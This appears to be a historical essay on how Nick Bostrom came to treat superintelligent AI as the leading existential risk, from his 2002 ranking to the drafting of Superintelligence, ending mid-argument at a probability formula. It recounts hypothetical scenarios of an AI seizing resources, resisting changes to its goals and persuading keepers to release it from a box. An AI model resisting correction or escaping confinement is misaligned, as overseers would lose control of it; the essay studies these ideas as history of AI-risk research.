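# How Nick Bostrom came to rank AI as the foremost existential risk, 2002–2014

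## Where AI stood in Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for disasters that would destroy the long-term future of intelligent life from Earth, and ranked the main candidates. Among the sudden disasters, he placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth, below nanotechnology weapons, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger from AI.

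### Bostrom's background

According to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, he took a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, then studied physics and computational neuroscience, and did his doctorate at the London School of Economics between 1996 and 2000. He then taught at Yale until 2002.

Bostrom's doctorate centred on the Doomsday argument, which uses probability theory to estimate how long humanity will last. The argument treats each of us as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far. A random person has a one in two chance of being among them if 200 billion people ever live, but a one in 2,000 chance if 200 trillion do. Finding ourselves this early therefore favours the shorter future by a factor of 1,000. Bostrom did not accept this conclusion, because he thought that the argument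 might be sound in theory but that our actual situation fails some of the conditions it needs. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) compared Bostrom's interest in extinction at this time to an insurance agent's, because he did not expect doomsday soon but wanted to know the odds.

Bostrom was also a transhumanist, part of a loose movement of people who hope to overcome human biological limits through technology. In 1996 he joined the Extropian mailing list, where libertarian transhumanists discussed uploading minds, abolishing death and building superintelligent machines. He kept some distance from their politics. In a 1997 reply on the history of transhumanism, he explained that extropians added something like anarcho-capitalism to the shared creed, and mentioned that he was about to meet the philosopher David Pearce to plan an association of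 their own. In his *Announcement* of the World Transhumanist Association in February 1998, he said it aimed to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline and to publicise the risks of new technology along with the benefits. In a 1999 reply on dangers to transhumanism, he wrote that anticipating and averting threats ought to be half of what transhumanists did.

### The 1998 case for superintelligence

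Bostrom defined a superintelligence in an online *FAQ* (1998) as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he outlined a case for expecting one in the first third of the twenty-first century.

Bostrom began with hardware. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 synapses each. Signals cross a synapse about 100 times a second, and each carries perhaps 5 bits. The product is roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, which Bostrom treated as close to an upper bound because much of the brain's activity looks redundant. His lower figure, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the human retina with the computing power that robot vision needs for the same task and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of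 December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, about six doublings short of Moravec's figure and sixteen short of the upper bound. Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected machines to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

Bostrom proposed that the software imitate how the brain learns. His main evidence that this might be manageable was the flexibility of the cortex. In one experiment on newborn ferrets, researchers routed visual signals into the region that normally handles hearing, and it became sensitive to visual features. If one patch of cortex can learn another's job, genes probably do not specify the wiring in much detail, and engineers have less to copy. Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012.

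Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow quickly after human-level AI, because AIs would help build better AIs, faster chips would speed up the AIs already running, and one machine could copy another's skills without repeating its training. He mentioned danger only briefly, near the end. He called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that such machines would never harm people, and predicted that people would probably build them even without a guarantee.

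When Bostrom ranked AI fourth in 2002, he had already argued in a published paper that superintelligence could be a few decades away, so discovering that it might come soon cannot fully explain why he later ranked it higher. He was also more cautious than the paper's abstract suggests. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50% and noted that outlining a case for something leaves room for a case against it.

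### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom first presented his paper on existential risks in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation devoted to nanotechnology. He posted a version of *Existential Risks* (2001) to the Extropian list in May, and the journal version appeared in March 2002.

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. He defined them as risks whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A permanent dictatorship could therefore qualify even if it killed nobody, while a decade of worldwide Nazi-style rule would not, because humanity could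 recover.

He then divided existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never reaches "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with far greater mental and physical capacities than ours. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

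Bostrom ordered the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo")
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as an accelerator experiment that destroys the Earth
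9. Naturally occurring disease
10. An asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom meant the order more as "a basis for further discussion" than as a firm claim, so the difference between neighbouring places deserves little weight. Third place went to the risk that we live in a simulation that gets shut down, which rests on an argument he was finishing at the time. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2001) held that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it becomes posthuman, posthuman civilisations almost never simulate their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He thought it would be intellectually dishonest to omit the shutdown risk until someone refuted the argument. Leaving that risk aside, AI came third among the dangers that people could bring about with their own technology, ahead of engineered disease.

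### The machine and the mathematical problem

The AI entry is about 90 words long. It describes a scenario in which people build the first superintelligence and mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate them, with its intellectual advantage giving it the power to do so. In Bostrom's example, the makers tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to gain more computing power, killing the person who asked.

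Bostrom described the error as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. People want the answer to a mathematical problem for the sake of other things and would not trade their lives for it, but the machine has the answer as its highest goal and nothing to weigh against it. It can cause harm without hating anyone, by doing exactly what its makers told it to do.

The idea had come up earlier on the mailing lists. In March 1999 Billy Brown wrote that he could not imagine a superintelligent machine caring about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom's reply (1999) began "Why not?" In the 2002 example, such a machine has a reason to care. But Bostrom did not yet argue that a mistake of this kind was likely or hard to avoid, and he assumed the machine would be powerful without explaining how it would become so. For further analysis he referred readers to a single work, by Eliezer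 Yudkowsky, a fellow member of the Extropian list.

In a note, Bostrom put the chance of the scenario familiar from films, in which robots of roughly human ability exterminate humanity in a conventional war, as extremely small. He also warned of a "good-story bias" that leads people to overrate disasters that make exciting plots compared with those that don't, such as a sudden extinction with no heroes.

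### AI among the shrieks and whimpers

More of the paper concerns AI than its fourth-place ranking suggests, because the ranking covers only the bangs. All three shrieks that Bostrom described also involve superintelligence in some way.

Bostrom listed a takeover by an upload first among the shrieks. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that the mind continues in software. An upload could run faster than a biological brain and could improve its own design. Each improved version would be better at making the next improvement, and if this happened suddenly, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed at their existing level. Khatchadourian recounts that the statistician I. J. Good had called this kind of runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". The upload might then prevent anyone else from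 reaching the same level, and the future would reflect one person's preferences.

Flawed superintelligence came next. This is the same badly programmed machine that appears among the bangs, but here it takes over and carries out its faulty goals without the outcome counting as extinction. The last was a repressive world regime. Bostrom noted that a small group could found one if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals, in which case the danger comes from the machine's owners, since the machine works as intended.

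One of the whimpers also involves machines. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them would be fast. Those that spent resources on anything unproductive, including most of what people value, might lose out to those that did not. Bostrom suggested that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, might be able to prevent this. Examples would include a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

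Bostrom wrote that the shrieks appeared to have substantial probability, but he did not compare them with the bangs or give any individual scenario a numerical probability. Readers therefore cannot add up the AI entries to rank AI against nanotechnology. The paper does show that by 2002 he saw several distinct ways superintelligence could be a threat, including through a programming mistake.

### The greater attention to nanotechnology

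Molecular nanotechnology is the hypothetical ability to build machines atom by atom, including machines that copy themselves. Bostrom's entry on its deliberate misuse runs to more than 300 words. He imagined robots the size of bacteria that feed on organic matter and could eat the biosphere, poison it or block out the sun. They looked easier to build than a defence against them, which implied a period of vulnerability. Regulation would be difficult because the work would need neither rare isotopes nor large factories. Even with a defence against terrorists, rival states would have strong incentives to build up their arsenals and strike first.

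The policy sections also give more attention to nanotechnology than to AI. Bostrom imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, a device that can construct a wide range of objects to atomic precision. In his scenario, designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, other laboratories are close behind, and no reliable defence exists. He argued that states should then form a coalition to restrict and monitor assemblers, put pressure on any country that refused to join, and use force as a last resort, even against a country that had attacked nobody. He considered pressing ahead without regulation a form of aggression because it put everyone else at risk. He did not work out a comparable plan for dealing with a country that was building an unsafe superintelligence.

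Nanotechnology was also his leading example of differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order. In that discussion he treated superintelligence mainly as something to promote, since it could help against other risks if it came before nanotechnology.

The paper may devote so much space to nanotechnology partly because of its audience. Bostrom announced the draft on the Foresight Institute's site in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, where he said it gave particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. He also had more material to draw on, since Foresight and others had already written about regulating nanotechnology and about nanotechnological arms races. Length is therefore weaker evidence of his views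 than the ranking, though the two are consistent on nanotechnology.

Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time limit for this figure. It covers all the risks together, so AI's share cannot be inferred from it.

### Three tests for ranking a risk first

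Whether and when Bostrom came to rank AI first depends on what counts as ranking it first. Three kinds of evidence are relevant.

The clearest evidence of how Bostrom ranked the risks is a stated order of probability. By that measure, he did not rank AI first in 2002. He listed nanotechnology first among the "bangs", and although superintelligence appeared throughout the "shrieks", he never ranked the risks in one class against those in another.

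In 2002 Bostrom urged people to give priority to existential risks as a group, and did not say that AI deserved the most attention. Probability alone does not determine which risk deserves the most attention. Bostrom wrote that, other things being equal, a risk is more serious if it is substantial and if our actions can change it, so a person could sensibly give priority to a less likely danger that more work would reduce.

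The last indicator is the share of a person's work that a risk takes up. It is easier to measure than the others but also easier to misread, because people also choose subjects to suit their talents or funding, or to fill gaps that others have left. Bostrom lists nine journal papers published by the end of 2002. Five concern the Doomsday argument and related puzzles about reasoning from one's own existence, and only the 1998 paper is mainly about AI. He published a second AI paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, in a journal in 2003, but Nanotechnology Now's *Nick Bostrom* (2001), an interview from that December, already mentions it.

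## From one hazard among many to a special case, 2003–2008

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that superintelligence would be unlike any other technology and that its first goal might decide humanity's future. He concluded that people should build it, with great care, as soon as possible. He ranked no risks in the six-page paper, which his website describes as "cursory notes", and gave no probability for an AI disaster, so it is not evidence that AI had moved up from the fourth place he gave it in 2002. But he did develop his 2002 idea that a superintelligence that went well could remove most of the other dangers, which gave AI a role no other hazard had.

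### Why superintelligence is unlike other technologies

Bostrom's main reason was that a superintelligence would take over the work of inventing. It would be better at research than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so people might never need to invent anything again. It would soon develop the technologies people could already foresee, including molecular nanotechnology. That in turn would bring self-reproducing space probes, weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power, and an end to ageing.

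Bostrom still expected, as he had in 1998, that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. He now thought this step might take only days, though he did not calculate that figure. *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to critics published the same year, defended giving a substantial probability to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years.

A general superintelligence would also make its own plans, so Bostrom thought we should regard it as an agent rather than a tool. Its motives need not resemble ours. Human slaves generally want to be free, but a machine could have no desire to revolt because its highest goal was to serve humanity. Its only goal could equally be to make as many paperclips as possible. This is an early version of what he later named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

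### Why the first goal matters so much

In 2003 Bostrom gave reasons for what he had only assumed in 2002, that a badly programmed superintelligence would have the power to kill everyone. He argued that the first superintelligence would plan better than anyone else and have technologies nobody else had. It would quite possibly have no rival, and could kill, persuade or obstruct anyone who stood in its way. Locking it in an isolated computer with only a text screen might not help, because it might talk its keepers into letting it out.

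He then argued that such a machine would keep whatever goal it started with, because an agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. A machine whose only goal is to cure disease could be able to rewrite itself to care only about chess, but it would have reason not to, since it would then cure fewer diseases. Bostrom compared this to friendship, saying that somebody who seeks to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend.

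Bostrom limited the argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives that change with their circumstances, and may have no top goal. He took this as a reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure, so that a friendly machine would stay friendly. But the same structure would also preserve a bad goal. His paperclip machine would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change its goal, and its makers might not get a second chance to set it.

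Bostrom described two ways a machine could end up with the wrong goal. Its makers might deliberately build it to serve only them, or well-meaning programmers might make a mistake in designing its goal system. A big mistake could lead the machine to turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. A less obvious one could produce a false utopia, which looks desirable to us now but lacks something essential to human flourishing.

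He still did not argue that such mistakes were likely, and he even suggested that the machine could help prevent them. Instead of defining a goal in full detail, programmers could ask the superintelligence to work out what they meant, or what they would want after thinking about it for a very long time. But this only helps if the machine already has the goal of acting on the answer, because a machine built to make paperclips could understand its programmers' intentions perfectly and still have no reason to follow them.

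### Which technology should come first

Bostrom based his conclusion about timing on a comparison with nanotechnology. He thought that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk at some point. A superintelligence that turned out well could then prevent people from using nanotechnology in war or terrorism, but nanotechnology would offer no comparable protection against the risk from AI. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers in turn.

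To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that AI carries a 20% risk of existential disaster and nanotechnology a 10% risk, and that a friendly superintelligence would remove the nanotechnology risk. If AI comes first, humanity faces only the AI risk and has an 80% chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, it faces both risks, and the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. In this example, AI should therefore come first even though it is twice as dangerous as nanotechnology.

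This calculation assumes that waiting does nothing to make AI safer. Suppose instead that researchers use the extra time to halve the AI risk to 10%. Then nanotechnology first gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which is slightly better than 80%. The two orders are equally good when the delay brings the AI risk down to about 11%. More generally, if *a* is the AI risk without a delay, *b* the AI risk after one and *n* the nanotechnology risk, it is better for nanotechnology to come first when

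(1 − *n*)(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

The smaller the nanotechnology risk, the less the delay has to reduce the AI risk to be worthwhile. If nanotechnology carried a risk of only 1%, waiting would be worthwhile even if safety work cut the AI risk only from 20% to 19%.

The conclusion therefore depends on how much waiting would lower the AI risk, which Bostrom did not estimate. He asked for both care and speed without saying how much speed to give up for more care. Nanotechnology might also shorten the wait, since the first application he listed for it was "very powerful computers", which could make AI easier to build. He returned to timing at greater length in *Superintelligence*.

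Bostrom's 2003 recommendation to develop superintelligence as soon as possible does not reveal whether he thought AI or nanotechnology was more dangerous. By the numbers above, developing AI first is better even if AI is the larger risk. He did call the military or terrorist use of nanotechnology a serious threat to the long-term survival of intelligent life.

### What came from Yudkowsky

When Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about superintelligence on the Extropian list in December 1998, Bostrom was the more cautious of the two. This suggests that Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known advocates of work on AI risk, did not persuade Bostrom to worry about it.

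Yudkowsky (1998) expected superintelligent beings to follow whatever was objectively moral, because the reasoning that made it moral would bind them too. Bostrom doubted this, since some very intelligent people are wicked and a being can recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. He wanted programmers to build in strong moral drives, based on a morality that greatly values human survival. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer" and wanted an AI that would look for correct answers instead of being given them. He also asked how anyone would define "human". If the definition were too rigid, the machine might keep people alive for ever in misery and forbid them even to relieve their boredom.

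Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that this risk was slim and that safeguards could reduce it, such as a clause letting humans overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. He also said he hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on how to control a superintelligence. They also disagreed about timing. Yudkowsky thought delay would always make things worse, while Bostrom regarded "sooner is better" as a good rule of thumb with exceptions that depended, for instance, on the state of nanotechnology.

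In another exchange two months later, on 23 February 1999, Bostrom argued that a being with a fundamental value does not want to change it, just as people do not try to abolish their survival instinct when they learn that it comes from evolution. Yudkowsky answered that he could write an AI that operates without initial goals. Bostrom thought this was impossible in principle, because intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, which needs a purpose. He gave the example of a military commander who feels nothing but still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy. The next day Bostrom considered what would happen if selection pressures produced AIs with selfish values, which might annihilate humanity and take its resources.

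By early 1999, Bostrom had therefore already written in his posts that intelligence does not guarantee good motives and that a machine would protect the goals it has, two of the central ideas in the 2003 paper. He was fairly relaxed then about getting the goals right. He suggested that the problem gets easier with superintelligence, since programmers could simply give the machine the desire to interpret its values as they intended.

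Yudkowsky's excitement about AI then turned to terror, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), a book that includes a history of FHI. He began the early design work on what he named Friendly AI, meaning machines that would reliably aim to benefit people. Bostrom pointed readers to this work in 2002, and in 2003 he cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* when he wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness.

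Bostrom's evidence that a confined AI might escape also came from Yudkowsky. In the "AI box" experiments, Yudkowsky played the AI in a text conversation and tried to persuade another person to release him. Bostrom called the results preliminary, and they are weak evidence about machines because both players were human. Bostrom's warning about a false utopia may also owe something to Yudkowsky, since it resembles his 1998 objection that a badly defined value could create a hell. This is only a guess, because Bostrom did not cite him for it.

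The origin of the paperclip example is disputed. On LessWrong, a site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, contributors to the LessWrong Wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom's 2003 paper with the first description. Editors of a later LessWrong entry, *paperclip maximizer*, at one point traced the example to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, then changed the attribution to a mention by Yudkowsky on the Extropian list. Yudkowsky did mention a machine devoted to making paperclips there in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. But Bostrom may have written the paper by then, and he named no source for the example.

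They also drew different lessons from it. Bostrom imagined programmers who make a mistake when they design the goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to us. Wording the goal carefully would help in Bostrom's case but not in Yudkowsky's.

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection with chapters on dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), in which he argued that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He had circulated a draft by August 2006, and even some people who shared his concern objected to it. Yudkowsky had used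 an article by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard as an example of technical failure, because the article described AI in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused this general framework with one particular kind of neural network.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky later wrote a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which they had drafted by 2011 and Cambridge University Press published in 2014. Much of it concerns other questions, such as racial bias in a bank's lending software and whether a machine could have moral status. On safety, it compares a general AI with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its individual moves, because a machine whose moves they could predict would have played no better than they did.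 They could only be confident that its moves would tend towards winning positions. Engineers who build an AI for many tasks are in a similar position, except that no rulebook defines a good outcome. They have to check what the system is trying to do, because they cannot list everything it might do. The Deep Blue passage cites earlier work by Yudkowsky, so the argument is probably his, but the chapter does not otherwise show who contributed what.

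### FHI's early agenda

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. According to Ough, Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift up to then, and a small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years.

AI was not the main subject at the Future of Humanity Institute in these years. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford researchers worked on cognitive enhancement, such as improving memory or concentration. Over the first few years their interests settled into three areas: technologies that could change the human condition, catastrophic and existential risks, and methods for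 thinking about such uncertain subjects. They also held a workshop on whole brain emulation in 2007 and published a roadmap for it in 2008.

FHI did much less work on AI than on enhancement at this time, but money had a lot to do with that. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to bring in funding. Sandberg, one of the three, wrote in 2024 that AI was among the risks that most concerned them, even though it was not yet a core part of their academic research. By then FHI had long been known for its work on AI, so his account is weaker evidence than something written at the time would be.

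### Where AI stood by 2008

Bostrom's 2006 talk at the Singularity Summit, published as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), is better evidence. He went through the "bangs" again. Nanotechnological weapons still came first, but badly programmed superintelligence was now second, ahead of the shutdown of a simulation and nuclear war.

This is an apparent rise of two places since 2002, but Bostrom told the audience that the listing was somewhat arbitrary. It did not necessarily show the greatest risks at that moment, since nobody yet had nanotechnological weapons. He was considering what might ever cause an existential disaster, and on that basis both nanotechnological weapons and superintelligence would rank high. He was less worried about nuclear war with existing arsenals. The setting may also have influenced what he said, because the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence,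 where Yudkowsky worked, hosted the event. Among possible remedies, Bostrom listed Friendly AI research alongside disease surveillance and asteroid tracking, and said he was not claiming these were the best things to do.

Bostrom did not put AI first in his writing for philosophers either. In *The Future of Humanity*, an essay he circulated in a longer version in 2007 and published in 2009, he traced the century's most severe existential risks to expected technologies, and named biotechnology, nanotechnology and superintelligent machines without ranking them. He now described his estimate of at least a 25% chance of existential disaster as applying to this century, although he had given no time limit in 2002. But he wrote about superintelligence in stronger terms than the other two technologies. He called its creation the most momentous event in the history of our species and, citing Yudkowsky's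 chapter, wrote that such machines could determine humanity's future and whether it has one.

In July 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, with Yudkowsky among the speakers. The organisers asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
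|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. AI tied for the most likely cause of extinction, although participants thought several other disasters were more likely to kill a million people. The median for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. Participants may have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone, but the medians of separate answers cannot show this.

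These were the participants' estimates, and Bostrom did not say whether he agreed. The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than most people do. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and they suspected that cognitive biases had affected the rest.

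They also asked for advice to policymakers, and the participants disagreed about AI and nanotechnology. Some wanted governments to avoid funding these technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to develop them, so that the right people would control them and could use them against other catastrophic risks. The second position is close to what Bostrom had argued about superintelligence in 2003.

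## How a book on all existential risks became a book on AI, 2009–2013

In 2009 Bostrom began a general book on existential risks. By January 2011 he had a draft about superintelligence, and AI had become the main subject of his writing. But when he publicly listed the biggest risks in 2012 and 2013, he named AI alongside nanotechnology and biotechnology and did not put it first.

### The chapter that outgrew the book

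Bostrom told Ross Andersen, for the *Aeon* profile *Omens* (2013), that he had written an early draft of part of the general book, including a chapter on risks from AI research. That chapter kept growing, so he moved it into a separate document and kept working on it there. Khatchadourian adds that Bostrom had also sketched chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, but many of the other problems came to seem less compelling.

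"Less compelling" could mean that Bostrom had decided the other dangers were less likely to destroy humanity, or just that he had found less to say about them. Sandberg recalls that the risks from superintelligent systems turned out to be much deeper and wider than expected, which would explain why the chapter grew even if Bostrom's estimates of the probabilities had stayed the same.

Bostrom gave a similar reason at the time. In October 2011 he told a group of Oxford transhumanists that his book was mainly about what happens once machines reach human level, and about the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. This problem had turned out to be complicated once he began to examine it. People could limit what the machine can do, for instance by confining it, or they could shape its goals. He was not fully convinced that any method or combination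 of methods he knew of would work.

Bostrom had been less worried about controlling AI in 1999. If he now thought control was harder, he had a reason to think an AI disaster was more likely. But he did not compare the risk from AI with other existential risks.

The accounts disagree about when this happened. Andersen wrote that Bostrom began collecting notes for the general book in early 2012, which is too late, because Bostrom was already describing a book on superintelligence in October 2011. Sandberg dates the start to 2009 and says that people at an FHI conference in January 2011 received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. He wrote this many years later, but Khatchadourian also places the general book around 2009. Andersen may have misunderstood Bostrom or heard about a later stage of the writing.

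### The Asilomar meeting

According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom was struggling with the general book around the time AI researchers met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up a panel on the field's long-term future. Bostrom is not among the 25 participants named in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

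In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement by machines, and about a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. One group suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to nearer problems. Other groups discussed privacy, malicious software that can learn, and who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. But the panel saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

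Horvitz and Selman gave few detailed reasons for the scepticism, but the field's slow progress was probably one. Asilomar had also hosted a famous 1975 meeting on genetic engineering, when biologists had only recently learned to modify genes and had paused some of their research. AI researchers, by contrast, called their progress somewhat disappointing.

Khatchadourian lists several questions that the idea of an intelligence explosion left open, including whether intelligence has an upper limit, whether better software would be enough without slow learning from experience, and whether a program could rewrite itself extensively without breaking. Bart Selman told him that people found the subject interesting but academic, because "it's not going to happen".

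These open questions are an equally good reason to doubt any confident forecast about an intelligence explosion, whether it says one will happen or that one won't. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, thought it would be hubris to claim 99% certainty that we are safe for fifty years.

The panel is unlikely to have turned Bostrom towards AI, because he wasn't there and most of its members disagreed with him. Khatchadourian uses the meeting only to date the book and does not call it a cause.

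### Whether progress in AI caused the change

Ough connects FHI's turn to AI with the end of an "AI winter", a period of little progress or interest in the field. In his account, advances in machine learning led Bostrom and his colleagues to spend more time on AI in the early 2010s, the same period in which Bostrom started his book on catastrophic risks.

The most important of these advances was deep learning, which trains large neural networks to find complex patterns in data. Khatchadourian writes that it improved dramatically from 2010, as researchers got much more data and cheap, powerful graphics processors. The best-known early result came in autumn 2012, when a network built at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

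That result came too late to explain the book. If Sandberg is right about the manuscript, Bostrom had a draft more than a year and a half earlier. By then FHI had also begun hiring for AI safety, starting with Stuart Armstrong in 2011. In January 2012 it advertised a three-year fellowship on machine superintelligence and the future of AI. Sandberg forwarded the notice to the Extropian list as *Oxford* (2012).

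Earlier progress could still have had some influence. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's January 2011 conference, so the institute was in touch with people who were trying to build general AI. But attendees do not seem to have expected a sudden breakthrough. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) report that respondents at the conference gave IBM's Watson computer a median 64.5% chance of beating the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month, which it did.

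Deep learning probably did more for the book's reception. Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that, about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. *Superintelligence* came out around that time.

Sandberg gives a different reason for the institute's change of direction. By 2010, he says, its work on cognitive enhancement was ending, and the field seemed likely to have little impact over the next few years compared with AI and catastrophic risks. In 2011 FHI secured £1.2 million from the Oxford Martin School for 2012–2014, to study the long-range effects of future technologies. The grant let it do more work on AI, but Bostrom had drafted his manuscript before the funding began.

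### What colleagues contributed

Bostrom discussed the work in progress with an FHI study group on artificial general intelligence, whose members also wrote related papers. Khatchadourian reports that Sandberg once spent days with Bostrom on a single problem, reducing a whiteboard full of diagrams to one box and three arrows.

Sandberg's main subject was whole brain emulation, on which he and Bostrom had written the 2008 roadmap. Emulation offers a second way to reach superintelligence. Engineers would have to copy a brain in great detail, but they might not need to understand how it produces intelligence. At the 2011 conference, 32 people answered a question about what the first human-level machine would most likely be like. Eight expected it to be extremely close to biology, 12 expected it to be substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 expected it to be completely artificial.

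Armstrong worked on the relation between intelligence and goals, and published a defence of the orthogonality thesis in 2013. He also argued that a small advantage in intelligence could matter. Humans are only slightly more intelligent than chimpanzees, he told Andersen, yet there are seven billion of us while they are endangered. This is a good reason to think that a modest difference can become decisive, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly that would happen, because humans took many thousands of years to turn their advantage into control of the planet.

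Daniel Dewey was a software engineer at Google when he sent Bostrom an unsolicited paper on the motivations of intelligent agents. FHI hired him a year later, in 2012. He argued that if a powerful machine fully carried out almost any goal, humans could not survive. It might take the Earth apart to build solar panels, with no more regard for us than builders have for an ant colony.

Carl Shulman, a researcher connected with Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, helped with strategy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* wrote that he had spent two weeks in Oxford working with FHI staff almost every day. According to the comment, researchers at the two institutes had talked for thousands of hours, and much of their strategy work from the previous five years was going into Bostrom's forthcoming book. They had published almost none of it, so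 it is hard to tell which ideas were Shulman's.

Toby Ord's contribution is easier to trace. In a 2010 paper, he, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg considered what happens when an analysis gives a disaster a very low probability but the analysis itself might be wrong. Bostrom used their argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the analysis is sound, then

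P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

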